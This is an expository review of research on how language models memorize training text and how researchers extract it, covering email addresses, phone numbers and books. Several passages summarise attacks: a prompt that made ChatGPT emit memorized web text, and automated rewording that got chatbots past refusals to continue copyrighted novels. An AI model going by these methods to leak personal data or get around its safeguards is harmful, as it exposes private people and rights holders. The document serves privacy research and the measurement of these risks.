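Planting can establish cause because the experimenter decides at random which texts go in, so a difference between planted and unplanted texts must come from the training. The comparison is necessary because models can reproduce text they never trained on. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers removed 1,000 sequences from the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters, and the model could still produce a significant number of them word for word. Without that control, a tester would have counted them as memorized. Selvam and Ghosh report no score for Mistral-7B before fine-tuning, so guessing may account for part of their 8.8 per cent.

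It is less certain that canaries behave like real personal text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) compares repeated children's stories with stories followed by random tokens, and warns that the stories with random tokens may be less representative of the documents language models memorize. Real facts also appear in varied wording. When Wei and colleagues planted many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, attacks that started from only a name worked better on the larger model, at least at high copy counts. Tests that plant exact copies may therefore understate the risk to people who are discussed on many web pages.

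Carlini and colleagues found in 2018 that the exact wording around the secret made little difference. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, shows that the secret's position can make a very large difference. The researchers fine-tuned models on canaries that appeared either in the input or in the text the model had to predict. A model could copy a secret from its input and still fail to recall it once the input was gone, even after extensive repetition. When training required the model to predict the secret from its surroundings, later recall could become reliable. Measured memorization also changed with when a canary appeared and which other canaries were present, even though the number of copies stayed the same.

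Furukawa and Oprea's success rates should not be applied to everything that users type. Fine-tuning for chatbots normally adjusts the parameters to predict only the replies, and they made sure that the personal details appeared in those replies. In many real conversations, a user mentions a personal detail, such as an illness, that the chatbot never repeats. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes the risk from details that appear only in the input as largely unexplored.

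The other difficulty is that these experiments are smaller than commercial training runs. Hubble's largest corpus has 500 billion tokens, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion, and commercial models have far more parameters than Hubble's 8 billion. Based on Hubble's results, a larger corpus should reduce memorization of a given secret and a larger model should increase it, but the experiments do not show which effect is stronger at commercial scale. A developer can find out by planting canaries in its own training data, as Google did with Smart Compose. Outsiders cannot add anything to the training data of a finished model, so they have to look for secrets that are already there.

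## Recovering training text from released models

The first such search of a large model was on GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages linked from Reddit. OpenAI had released the model but not the pages. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied how much of that text an outsider could recover using only the model's output and token probabilities. They had the model generate text at length, then searched it for any copied passages rather than for a particular person's data.

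### Generating, ranking and checking

They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, 200,000 with each of three methods. The first method gave the model only a marker for the beginning of a text. This produced a lot of repetition, including several hundred copies of one streaming site's user guidelines. The second made the choice of the first 20 tokens more random to vary how samples began. The third began each sample with five to ten tokens from other web pages.

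Nobody could check 600,000 samples by hand, so the team ranked them. The obvious measure is perplexity, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of a passage:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

Memorized passages should have low perplexity, but so does repetitive text such as "I love you. I love you. I love you." To filter out such text, Carlini and colleagues compared GPT-2's perplexity on a passage with a second measure of its predictability. One such measure was the passage's size after compression with zlib, a file compressor. Zlib greatly shrinks repetitive text but barely shrinks an unfamiliar name and telephone number, so a passage that GPT-2 predicts easily and zlib compresses badly may have been memorized. Other rankings compared GPT-2's perplexity on the passage with that of smaller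 GPT-2 models, or with its own perplexity on a lower-case copy.

The team tested 18 combinations of three ways of generating text and six ways of ranking it. They took 100 highly ranked samples from each combination and searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI then compared all 1,800 with the original training text. They identified 604 distinct memorized passages. The share of samples that were memorized ranged from 67 per cent for the best combination, which started from web text and ranked by the zlib comparison, to 3 per cent for the worst, which used random beginnings and perplexity alone.

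Most of the 604 memorized samples were text such as news, log files, licences and forum posts. Forty-six contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One sample included the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in a single training document. Some text was no longer on the web pages it came from. The model also joined unrelated fragments. In one sample, it described a real murder from 2013 and named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. Such a false statement does not meet the paper's definition of memorization, but it could do more harm than an accurate copy.

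These numbers don't give a rate of memorization. A third of the inspected samples contained memorized text, but the team had picked those samples because they looked suspicious. Dividing 604 by all 600,000 samples gives 0.1 per cent, which is too low because nobody inspected the rest.

### Giving the model a true prefix

A tester who has the training data can be more systematic. In discoverable extraction, the tester gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether it produces the true continuation. Usually the prefix is 50 tokens, or roughly 25 to 40 English words, and the model must produce the next 50 tokens exactly. The tester normally uses greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token, so each passage passes or fails on one attempt. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes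 this from extractable memorization, which covers only text that an attacker can obtain without the training data. For example, a hospital that trained a model on its discharge letters can test for discoverable extraction, but a stranger who has never seen the letters cannot.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how memorization grows by prompting models with true prefixes of training passages. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages extracted by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the number of copies of a passage in the training data and with the length of the prefix. The largest model completed 33 per cent of passages after a 50-token prefix and 65 per cent after a 450-token prefix.

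The percentages are this high because the sample deliberately included many passages with hundreds of copies. Carlini and colleagues estimated from a random sample that the largest model had memorized at least 1 per cent of the Pile.

Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never processed, which could explain why they complete more passages from their training data. To check, the researchers gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Larger GPT-2 models did hardly better than smaller ones. Better prediction therefore accounts for only a small part of the effect of model size.

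Model size is a poor guide to memorization when comparing models from different families. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has about 500 times fewer parameters. OPT was trained on a collection that overlaps with the Pile, after its builders had removed duplicates. The researchers could not tell whether the difference in memorization was due to careful data preparation or to differences in what the data contained. A comparison of three models trained on versions of the web corpus C4 better isolated the effect of removing duplicates. Deduplication cut the extraction rate from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent for passages with fewer than 35 copies. It did not help for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the deduplication software had missed many near-copies.

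### Counting repeated attempts

Greedy decoding is convenient for testers, but chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, and a user can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show that a single greedy attempt can miss text the model is able to reproduce. They gave a 12-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family, also trained on the Pile, the first half of a training passage. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens and then chose a wrong one, because the correct token was only the second most probable. The standard test would count this passage as not extracted. When the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the whole continuation.

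Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with this probability. If one attempt reproduces the target with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a passage has a probability of $p = 0.01$ of coming out in each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in $n = 100$ attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, or 63 per cent. Raising the chance to 90 per cent takes 230 attempts. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate $p$ without any attempts by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens.

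Allowing more attempts can greatly increase the extraction rate. On 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile, greedy decoding extracted 3.07 per cent from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, compared with 16.07 per cent with unlimited attempts. An attacker looking for a card number may need it to appear only once among thousands of wrong answers, because they can check each candidate elsewhere. For a user who asks only once or twice, the greedy rate can overstate the risk. With a smaller Pythia model, it took about 17 attempts before the number of emails with an even chance of appearing matched the number extracted by greedy decoding.

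With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. Hayes and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 10,000 messages from a spam collection that was not in the training data. With 500,000 attempts per message, 0.3 per cent of the unseen messages had at least a 90 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 per cent of the Enron emails. The comparison is imperfect because office email and spam are different kinds of text, but that difference probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

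### What came out of deployed chatbots

After pretraining, companies train their chatbots further to hold a conversation and decline some requests. This can make a model look much safer than it is. Nasr and colleagues first tried ordinary prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and only 0.02 per cent of the tokens it produced belonged to passages copied from the web. They then found an unusual request that made it produce web-like text instead of conversation, and this text contained about 150 times as much copied material.

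OpenAI had not published the training data, so the team compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. The attack did not work on the other commercial models they tried.

They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, and found that 16.9 per cent, or about 2,500, contained some that also appeared in the web collection. The number of people exposed could be different, because the search covered names, birthdays, social media handles and web addresses as well as contact details, and a match for a common name in nine terabytes of text shows very little. Nasr and colleagues describe recovering the details of "dozens of individuals". The search probably also missed some personal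 details copied from the training data, because the web collection lacked much of what the model had trained on. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found copied text in 150 of them, while the automatic comparison had found it in 70.

The same study has the best evidence that a failed extraction does little to show that a model has not memorized its training text. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, gave the chatbot the beginning of each, and asked for the next 50 tokens. It got them exactly right in 3.5 per cent of cases, although it had already produced all of these passages. A related model with less conversational training got 75 per cent right. Anyone who had run only this standard test on the chatbot would have concluded that it had memorized almost nothing.

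Tests on open models also miss some memorized text. The team prompted the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with random snippets of Wikipedia and compared the results with a list of 5,010 passages that true prefixes were known to extract. The snippets recovered 1,799 of the passages on the list, plus 618 that the true prefixes had missed.

The largest recoveries since then have been of books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Newer models have since replaced all four. They supplied the first sentence or so of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after automated rewording of the request, which sometimes took thousands of tries. The researchers counted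 only near-exact runs of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel; the cost excludes the rewording stage.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

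The settings differed from model to model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. GPT-4.1's figure is low because it refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. Most of the other runs on copyrighted books yielded 10 per cent of the text or less. A novel published after the models' training yielded nothing, as expected.

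Ahmed and colleagues were interested in copyright. Courts have disagreed on whether a model that memorized a work contains a copy of it, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. For privacy, the study mainly shows that refusals and output filters do not reliably hold back memorized text. It gives little evidence of how much personal information the models retain, because many copies of Harry Potter circulate online, while a private person's address may be on only one or two pages. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) tested an older open model directly for contact details and recovered the exact email address or telephone number for 16.6 per cent of 500 documents that contained one.

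### What developers report about their own models

Developers have their own training data, so they can run the true-prefix test on a scale that outsiders cannot. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), Google tests its Gemma family of open models on about a million passages from across the training data, with prefixes and continuations of 50 tokens. It detected memorization in every version trained without differential privacy, although the rate fell from one generation to the next. It detected none in a version trained with differential privacy.

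Carlini and colleagues warned in 2022 that memorization would probably get worse as models grew, unless developers acted to prevent it. Memorization has since gone down in the Gemma family, which Google attributes to changes in the models' design and training. Larger models still memorize more when everything else is equal, but other choices can evidently outweigh the effect of size.

Exact matching misses much memorized text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also counts approximate memorization, and finds it about 24 times as common as exact memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes the usual method, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the original and accepts a match if that number is small relative to the passage's length. This catches a passage with a few words changed, but not a reworded fact. If the hospital's model wrote that "the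 Karsund pilot was treated for a fit", neither exact nor approximate matching would detect it, although any colleague of Maria Lund would know it was about her.

Google also scanned the memorized outputs with software that detects personal information. The Gemma 3 report found none, and neither did *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the report on the company's commercial models of that year. The software flags too much rather than too little, which makes this more reassuring. But if there were few memorized outputs to scan, the model could still have memorized many passages containing personal information. To use invented numbers, suppose that one passage in 10,000 is memorized. A million tests would then yield 100 memorized passages, and if none of them contained personal details, the true share could still be as high as about 3 per cent. A corpus of a trillion tokens contains 10 billion passages of 100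 tokens, so a million would be memorized, and up to about 30,000 of those could contain personal details.

### Text a model can complete without memorizing it

All these studies treat a match with the training text as a sign of memorization. However, models can also complete text they were never trained on, as the experiment with 1,000 removed sequences showed. Some researchers therefore conclude that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization.

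Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that a match is good evidence if the model produces comparable unseen text much less often. They add that the experiments behind the objection overlooked near-copies, so some of the supposedly unseen text was in the training data. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters and public training data, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before its training ended and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after it ended. Given 50 tokens, the model completed the next 10 correctly for 7.54 per cent of the older passages and about 1.8 per cent of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. When the model had to produce the next 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74 per cent of the older passages and on one newer passage, which contained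 text from the training data.

The same comparison can test a single passage. The tester scores it by the probability that the model produces it, then counts how many of $N$ unseen passages of the same kind score at least as high. If that number is $k$, the test value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+k}{N+1}.$$

If four of 999 unseen passages score as high as the suspect one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent. An unseen passage from the same source would score this well at most once in 200 times, so the tester can say with some confidence that the model memorized the suspect passage.

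The comparison also exposes faulty attacks. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and takes success as a sign of memorization. It works on a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But Cooper and colleagues made it work equally well with Llama 2 on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, which a model from 2023 cannot have memorized. The method's success is therefore not evidence that the model memorized Gretzky's line, though it may have.

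Unseen text that is similar enough is hard to find. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester has to compare the existing ones with other authors' mysteries. Personal details raise a further problem because they are short. A short match is weak evidence for ordinary prose, but its strength depends on how easily the model could guess the answer. Ten random digits of a telephone number are very hard to guess, while a patient's city often is not, as the experiment with invented Reddit users showed. A minimum length would exclude the telephone number, so a test for personal details instead needs a comparison with people who are not in the training data.

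When a long passage passes such a test, the model almost certainly retained it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes an earlier argument that the text must be in the model's parameters because there is nowhere else it could be.

An attacker may be unable to extract a passage even if the model has memorized it. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1, with a later novel by the same author. By this comparison, the 70-billion-parameter model had memorized 68.5 per cent of the older book. Some passages counted as memorized even though they were too improbable to sample in practice. At a probability of $10^{-21}$, an attacker making a thousand attempts per second would need almost seven times the age of the universe for a 95 per cent chance of success. With 100,000 attempts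 per passage, an attacker could extract only 12.3 per cent of the book word for word.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison and comes out within a realistic number of attempts. Whether a passage meets the second condition depends on the best extraction method known at the time. A different search procedure can already find some of these improbable passages with about as much computation as 20 attempts. ChatGPT had seemed to be among the safest models Nasr and colleagues tested, until a single new attack made it leak more training text than any of the others.

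## Tests aimed at email addresses, phone numbers and names

Some researchers test directly whether a model reveals identifiers such as phone numbers, because recovering a famous novel from a model shows little about whether it would reveal a private person's number. Their tests differ mainly in the prompt, which may be the words that came before an address in the training text, the owner's name alone, or text that doesn't point to any particular person.

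### Starting from the context or from a name

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested whether GPT-Neo completes more email addresses correctly when prompted with the preceding text or with the owner's name. They took 3,238 pairs of a name and an email address from the Enron emails in the Pile, the model's training corpus. They left out Enron's own addresses because these follow an obvious formula (first name, dot, last name), so a correct answer would not be evidence of memorization. Given the 200 tokens before each address, the largest version of the model, with 2.7 billion parameters, completed 285 addresses correctly, or 8.8 per cent. It got one right when the prompt was "the email address of [name] is".

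The study concluded that the model had memorized many addresses but could rarely associate them with their owners. A prompt that imitated the header of a forwarded email, with the person's name after "Original Message" and "From:", did better and produced 40 correct addresses. The same prompt without "Original Message" and "From:" produced none. The model was apparently continuing familiar text more than associating a name with an address.

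Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model was guessing by repeating the header prompt with people whose addresses were not in the training corpus. The success rate fell from 1.24 to 0.19 per cent, so most of the 40 correct addresses did depend on the training data. When the prompt also gave the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, the model got 11.8 per cent right, and 37.1 per cent if the prompt included five other addresses at the same domain. But a short program that applied rules such as "first initial plus surname" got 15.8 and 46.9 per cent with the same information, so the model gives an attacker who knows the domain no advantage.

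An attacker also gains little from the 8.8 per cent. Huang and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the words before an address on a public page can read the address there too. The attack makes more sense if the attacker has only a redacted copy, or if the page has disappeared.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *ProPILE*, turned the name-based test into a tool for the people concerned. A user enters all but one of their own details, and the tool measures how readily the model supplies the missing one. If $a$ is the missing detail and $B$ the others, the tool counts the link between them as exposed when

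$$\Pr(a \mid B) > \Pr(a),$$

that is, when the other details make the missing one more probable than it would be without any context. They tried this on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and report that it could disclose a significant portion of the details in its training data. Tuning the prompt with access to the model's parameters and a few hundred training examples made the leakage much worse.

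However, the definition is too loose to test memorization. The name Maria Lund makes the address maria.lund@gmail.com more probable in any competent language model, even one that was never trained on any text about her.

### Filling gaps in court cases, emails and reviews

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, studied models fine-tuned on private text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, on the Enron emails, and on Yelp reviews of doctors, dentists and other health services. They then ran three attacks:

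- In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the text. The model generates several million tokens from an empty prompt, and the attacker collects the names and other details in them.
- In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence with a name blanked out, such as "On 3 March ... came in after a seizure". The model proposes up to 64 names. The attacker puts each into the gap and keeps the one that gives the whole sentence the lowest perplexity, so the words after the gap help as well as those before it.
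- In inference, the attacker also has a list of 100 candidates that includes the right one.

The table gives the success rates for a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The protected model used differential privacy with an epsilon of 8 (a smaller epsilon means a stronger guarantee).

| Attack | Dataset | No protection | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction (share of all details found) | Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% |
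| | Enron | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| | Health reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% |
| Reconstruction | Court cases | 18.3% | 0.6% |
| | Enron | 12.7% | 0.6% |
| | Health reviews | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Inference (100 candidates) | Court cases | 70.1% | 8.3% |
| | Enron | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| | Health reviews | 28.3% | 4.3% |

Blind guessing in the inference attack would succeed 1 per cent of the time, so the models trained with differential privacy still leaked something. On the court cases, Lukas and colleagues also tried removing PII before training, which cut extraction and reconstruction to zero and inference to 1 per cent. Those figures overstate the protection, because the same software both removed the details and counted the leaks. If it missed a name, the name stayed in the training text and any leak of it went uncounted. Both protections also made the model worse at predicting new text, raising its perplexity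 from 9 to 14 with differential privacy and to 16 with PII removal.

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so these percentages are mostly of historical interest. Lukas and colleagues excluded every detail that GPT-2 could already produce before fine-tuning, so famous names and easy guesses did not count as leaks. This precaution is still worth taking. Even with it, they noticed that the protected model trained on Enron revealed email addresses, usually ones that resembled the owner's name, but never a real phone number.

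### Real addresses and plausible ones

A model asked to continue "please send an email to" will almost always write something that looks like an email address, whether or not the address exists. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured how misleading this can be by repeating an earlier test in which researchers had reported 245 email addresses from 5,000 prompts. A GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 were in the Enron part of its training data, the Pile. It also wrote 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, of which 15 were real. A few of the others may belong to people whose details are elsewhere in the Pile, which the researchers did not check.

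The study's main results therefore count only strings on a list of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron emails in the Pile. One test gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a blank email header with lines such as "From:", "To:" and "Subject:" left empty. In three runs of 5,000 such prompts, GPT-J produced an average of 374 distinct real Enron addresses, which made up 7.5 per cent of the address-like strings it wrote. Prompts with the opening words of real training emails produced only slightly more, at 413. Real text helped more with phone numbers, producing 180 compared with 76 without it. An attacker who knows nothing about Enron can thus collect hundreds of real addresses, but cannot target particular people this way.

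Finding an address in the training data proves that it is real but not that the model remembered it, as Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has learned Enron's address format and some common American names will guess some real employees' addresses by chance. Phone numbers can also be guessed this way, since the numbers in one office often differ only in the last few digits.

The effect of repetition suggests that luck is not the main explanation. Across all 63 runs of the study, the models recovered 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred once in the training data (0.2 per cent), compared with 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times (26.9 per cent). The rate for phone numbers rose similarly, from 1.4 to 26.3 per cent. Pure guessing should not depend so heavily on the number of copies. Some of the rise could still come from memory and guessing combined, if a model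 memorised a frequent correspondent's name and guessed the address from it.

### How much the prompt gives away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (January 2026) argued in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that guessing explains most of the leakage in tests of this kind. They tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. The names, email addresses and phone numbers in the test came from mC4, the web collection the models were trained on. For each prompt they took a single greedy output of 15 tokens.

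Their central tool is a measure of how much of the answer is already in the prompt. The software converts both to lower case and strips out spaces and punctuation. It then finds the longest unbroken run of characters that they share, and divides its length by the length of the answer. For an email address, it treats the part before the @ sign and the domain separately and drops the ending, such as ".com". If the two parts have lengths $m$ and $n$, and their longest runs in common with the prompt have lengths $s$ and $t$, the overlap is

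$$c = \frac{s + t}{m + n}.$$

Suppose the prompt is "name: Maria Lund, email:", which becomes "namemarialundemail". The table works out the overlap for three addresses she might have.

| Address | Shared run before the @ | Shared run in the domain | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| maria.lund@gmail.com | "marialund", 9 of 9 | "mail", 4 of 5 | 13/14 = 0.93 |
| mlund@karsund.no | "lund", 4 of 5 | "und", 3 of 7 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
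| skipper58@gmail.com | one letter, 1 of 9 | "mail", 4 of 5 | 5/14 = 0.36 |

The top address can be guessed from the name, unlike the bottom one. Luo and colleagues suspect that English prompts make the models more likely to produce Gmail addresses because the word "email" in the prompt contains most of "gmail".

Given the 100 tokens before each identifier, the largest model reproduced 527 of about 48,750 email addresses (1.08 per cent) and 118 phone numbers (0.23 per cent). The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Recovery was close to zero in every language for addresses with an overlap below 0.5. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed by a digit or two.

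When the prompt contained only a name and sometimes one other detail, the largest model succeeded in 0.06 per cent of attempts, and more than four fifths of those successes were Gmail addresses. It also produced a few phone numbers in Russian, each time from a prompt that included an email address containing the number's digits.

Luo and colleagues' best evidence, which doesn't depend on the overlap measure, comes from running the same tests on 16,826 further cases whose email addresses were not in the training data. At each level of overlap, the model produced these unseen addresses about as often as the ones it had trained on. It cannot have memorised the unseen addresses, so it must have guessed them, and it probably guessed most of the others too. But with success rates near 1 per cent and samples of this size, memorisation could account for up to about a sixth of the 527 hits without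 producing a clear difference.

They also asked the models to list personal email addresses, using prompts that named no one. Only 0.29 per cent of the largest model's addresses were in its training data, and many of the outputs were generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@". They call this kind of leakage negligible, which seems too general, given that 7.5 per cent of GPT-J's addresses were real when the prompt was a blank header. The models and corpora differ, but so do the prompts, since a blank header looks like the beginning of a training document, unlike a polite request for a list.

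### Eighty-three documents from the Pile

Maricato reached nearly the opposite conclusion in August 2026 after testing Pythia-6.9B on 500 documents from its training corpus, the Pile. Of these, 300 contained an email address and 200 contained a phone number. For each document, Maricato gave the model the text just before the identifier and randomly sampled 32 continuations, then did the same with unrelated text. A document counted as leaked only if the exact identifier appeared in a continuation of its own text and in no continuation of the unrelated text.

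By this criterion, 83 of the 500 documents leaked (16.6 per cent). These were 64 of the 300 with an email address (21.3 per cent) and 19 of the 200 with a phone number (9.5 per cent). The rate was 35.8 per cent among the 95 code, markup and configuration files and 12.1 per cent among the 405 prose documents. Maricato argues that the control ties each leak to one document because it excludes addresses that the model writes in any setting.

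The table compares this test with the one by Luo and colleagues and another by Subramani and colleagues, who tested Pythia-6.9B on identifiers they had checked by hand.

| | Luo and colleagues | Subramani and colleagues | Maricato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | mGPT, 13 billion parameters | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Pythia, 6.9 billion |
| Corpus | mC4, 32 languages | The Pile | The Pile |
| Outputs per prefix | 1, greedy | 1, greedy | 32, random |
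| Email addresses recovered | 1.08% | 19.6% | 26.7% before the control, 21.3% after |
| Phone numbers recovered | 0.23% | 3.3% | 9.5% after the control |
| Control for guessing | Overlap with the prompt; unseen addresses | None | Mismatched prefix |

The number of attempts explains little of the gap for email addresses, because Subramani and colleagues recovered 19.6 per cent with one greedy output each, but it may matter more for phone numbers. Luo and colleagues' model was larger, which should have helped it recover more. Language doesn't explain the gap either, because Luo and colleagues' largest model recovered 21 of 2,000 addresses in English, almost exactly its overall rate.

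The remaining explanations are the corpus and the choice of addresses. Luo and colleagues mostly used passages in which one person's name appeared near an email address and an international phone number, which suggests ordinary contact details. Maricato selected documents by pattern alone, so the addresses may include mailing lists and support desks that recur in many files. Code is the most heavily duplicated content in the Pile. When Luo and colleagues tested GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile, it recovered only 0.95 per cent of Enron addresses. A model trained on the Pile can therefore score as low as mGPT when tested on different addresses.

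Differences in how often identifiers are repeated in the training data could produce a gap this large. About four fifths of the Enron addresses on Makhlouf and colleagues' list occur 13 times or fewer in the training data, and they recovered only about 0.5 per cent of those across all their runs. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Maricato reports how many copies of each identifier the training data contained, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

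### What the two controls miss

Testing with a mismatched prefix does not rule out that the model guessed an address from a name. For example, an invented page that the model has never processed might read "Maria Lund, harbour pilot. Write to maria.lund@gmail.com". Given the words before the address, the model has a fair chance of writing it within 32 attempts. Given "Peter Holm, ship's cook. Write to", it writes peter.holm@gmail.com and similar addresses instead. If Maria Lund's address appears only after her own prefix, Maricato's criterion would count the page as leaked. The test fails in the same way for a phone number if the prefix contains a fax number that differs from it by one digit.

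Repeated sampling makes such guesses easier. Huang and colleagues list ten common ways to form the first part of an address from a two-part name, so a model that has learned the domain could try all of them in 32 varied attempts. Both Huang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues found that models can produce email addresses that were not in the training data. Maricato's claim that a model cannot reproduce an identifier by chance if it was not in the training data is therefore false for email addresses, though it is nearly true for phone numbers with no similar number nearby.

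It is unclear how many of the 64 email leaks were guesses, because Maricato does not report how many of the addresses resembled a name in the prefix. The evidence for memorization is strongest for code. In a separate test on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, Maricato compared training documents with documents from the Pile's official test set, which the model had not trained on. For code from GitHub, the model's 24 attempts recovered an average of 71 per cent of the short word sequences in a training document's continuation, against 27 per cent for unseen documents. On Wikipedia and ordinary web pages, the difference was only about one percentage point. The 12.1 per cent rate for prose may still partly reflect memorization, since a model may memorize an address from a page footer without memorizing the page, but there is still no comparison with unseen identifiers for prose.

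The overlap filter has the opposite fault of discarding addresses that the model has memorized. If maria.lund@gmail.com appears on a hundred training pages, the model may well have memorized it, but the filter still removes it along with the guesses because its overlap with her name is 0.93. Addresses based on names are common. The average overlap was 0.50 even for the addresses that the model failed to recover, so a cut-off at 0.5 must exclude a large share of the data before the test begins.

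The filter can discard an address that is almost impossible to guess. Suppose the prompt mentions the Karsund Harbour Authority and the address is xk7@karsundharbour.no. All 14 letters of the domain are in the prompt, as is the "k" in "xk7", so the overlap is 15/17, or 0.88. But there are 46,656 possible combinations of three letters or digits, so a model that writes "xk7" on its only attempt has almost certainly memorized it. The overlap is high because the formula weights each part of the address by its length, and the part that is hard to guess is short.

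Even so, some of the largest model's hits pass the filter. An English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33 are very hard to explain as guesses. A Belarusian email address has an overlap of zero. The model may have memorized this address too, or it may have converted a name from Cyrillic letters, which the overlap measure would not detect.

Low overlap is therefore good evidence that the model memorized a particular hit, but the model may also have memorized hits with high overlap. Luo and colleagues' comparison with unseen addresses avoids this problem and supports their conclusion for the models they tested, but it does not support their broader suggestion that guessing explains the leakage reported in earlier studies. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison using the header prompt on GPT-Neo, which correctly predicted 40 of the addresses in its training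 data and about 6 of an equal number of unseen addresses. Some of that difference could arise if the unseen addresses had less familiar domains. Still, it is quite possible that mGPT mostly guesses while models trained on the Pile memorize much more.

### An experiment that would decide it

The missing test would run both controls on the same models and identifiers. For Pythia-6.9B, researchers would take identifiers from the Pile's training documents and official test set, and drop any test-set identifiers that also occur in the training data. They would sort both groups by overlap, type of identifier, and whether the document is code or prose, and count the copies of each training identifier. They would record one greedy output and 32 random ones for every prefix. They would do the same for mGPT, using pages from mC4 that were and were not in its training data.

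Each document would need three prefixes: its own, an unrelated one, and its own with the person's name replaced throughout by someone else's. If "Maria Lund" becomes "Peter Holm" and the model now writes peter.holm@gmail.com, it derived the address from the name. If it still writes maria.lund@gmail.com, it memorized the address along with the surrounding text. For phone numbers, the researchers would instead alter any similar number in the prefix.

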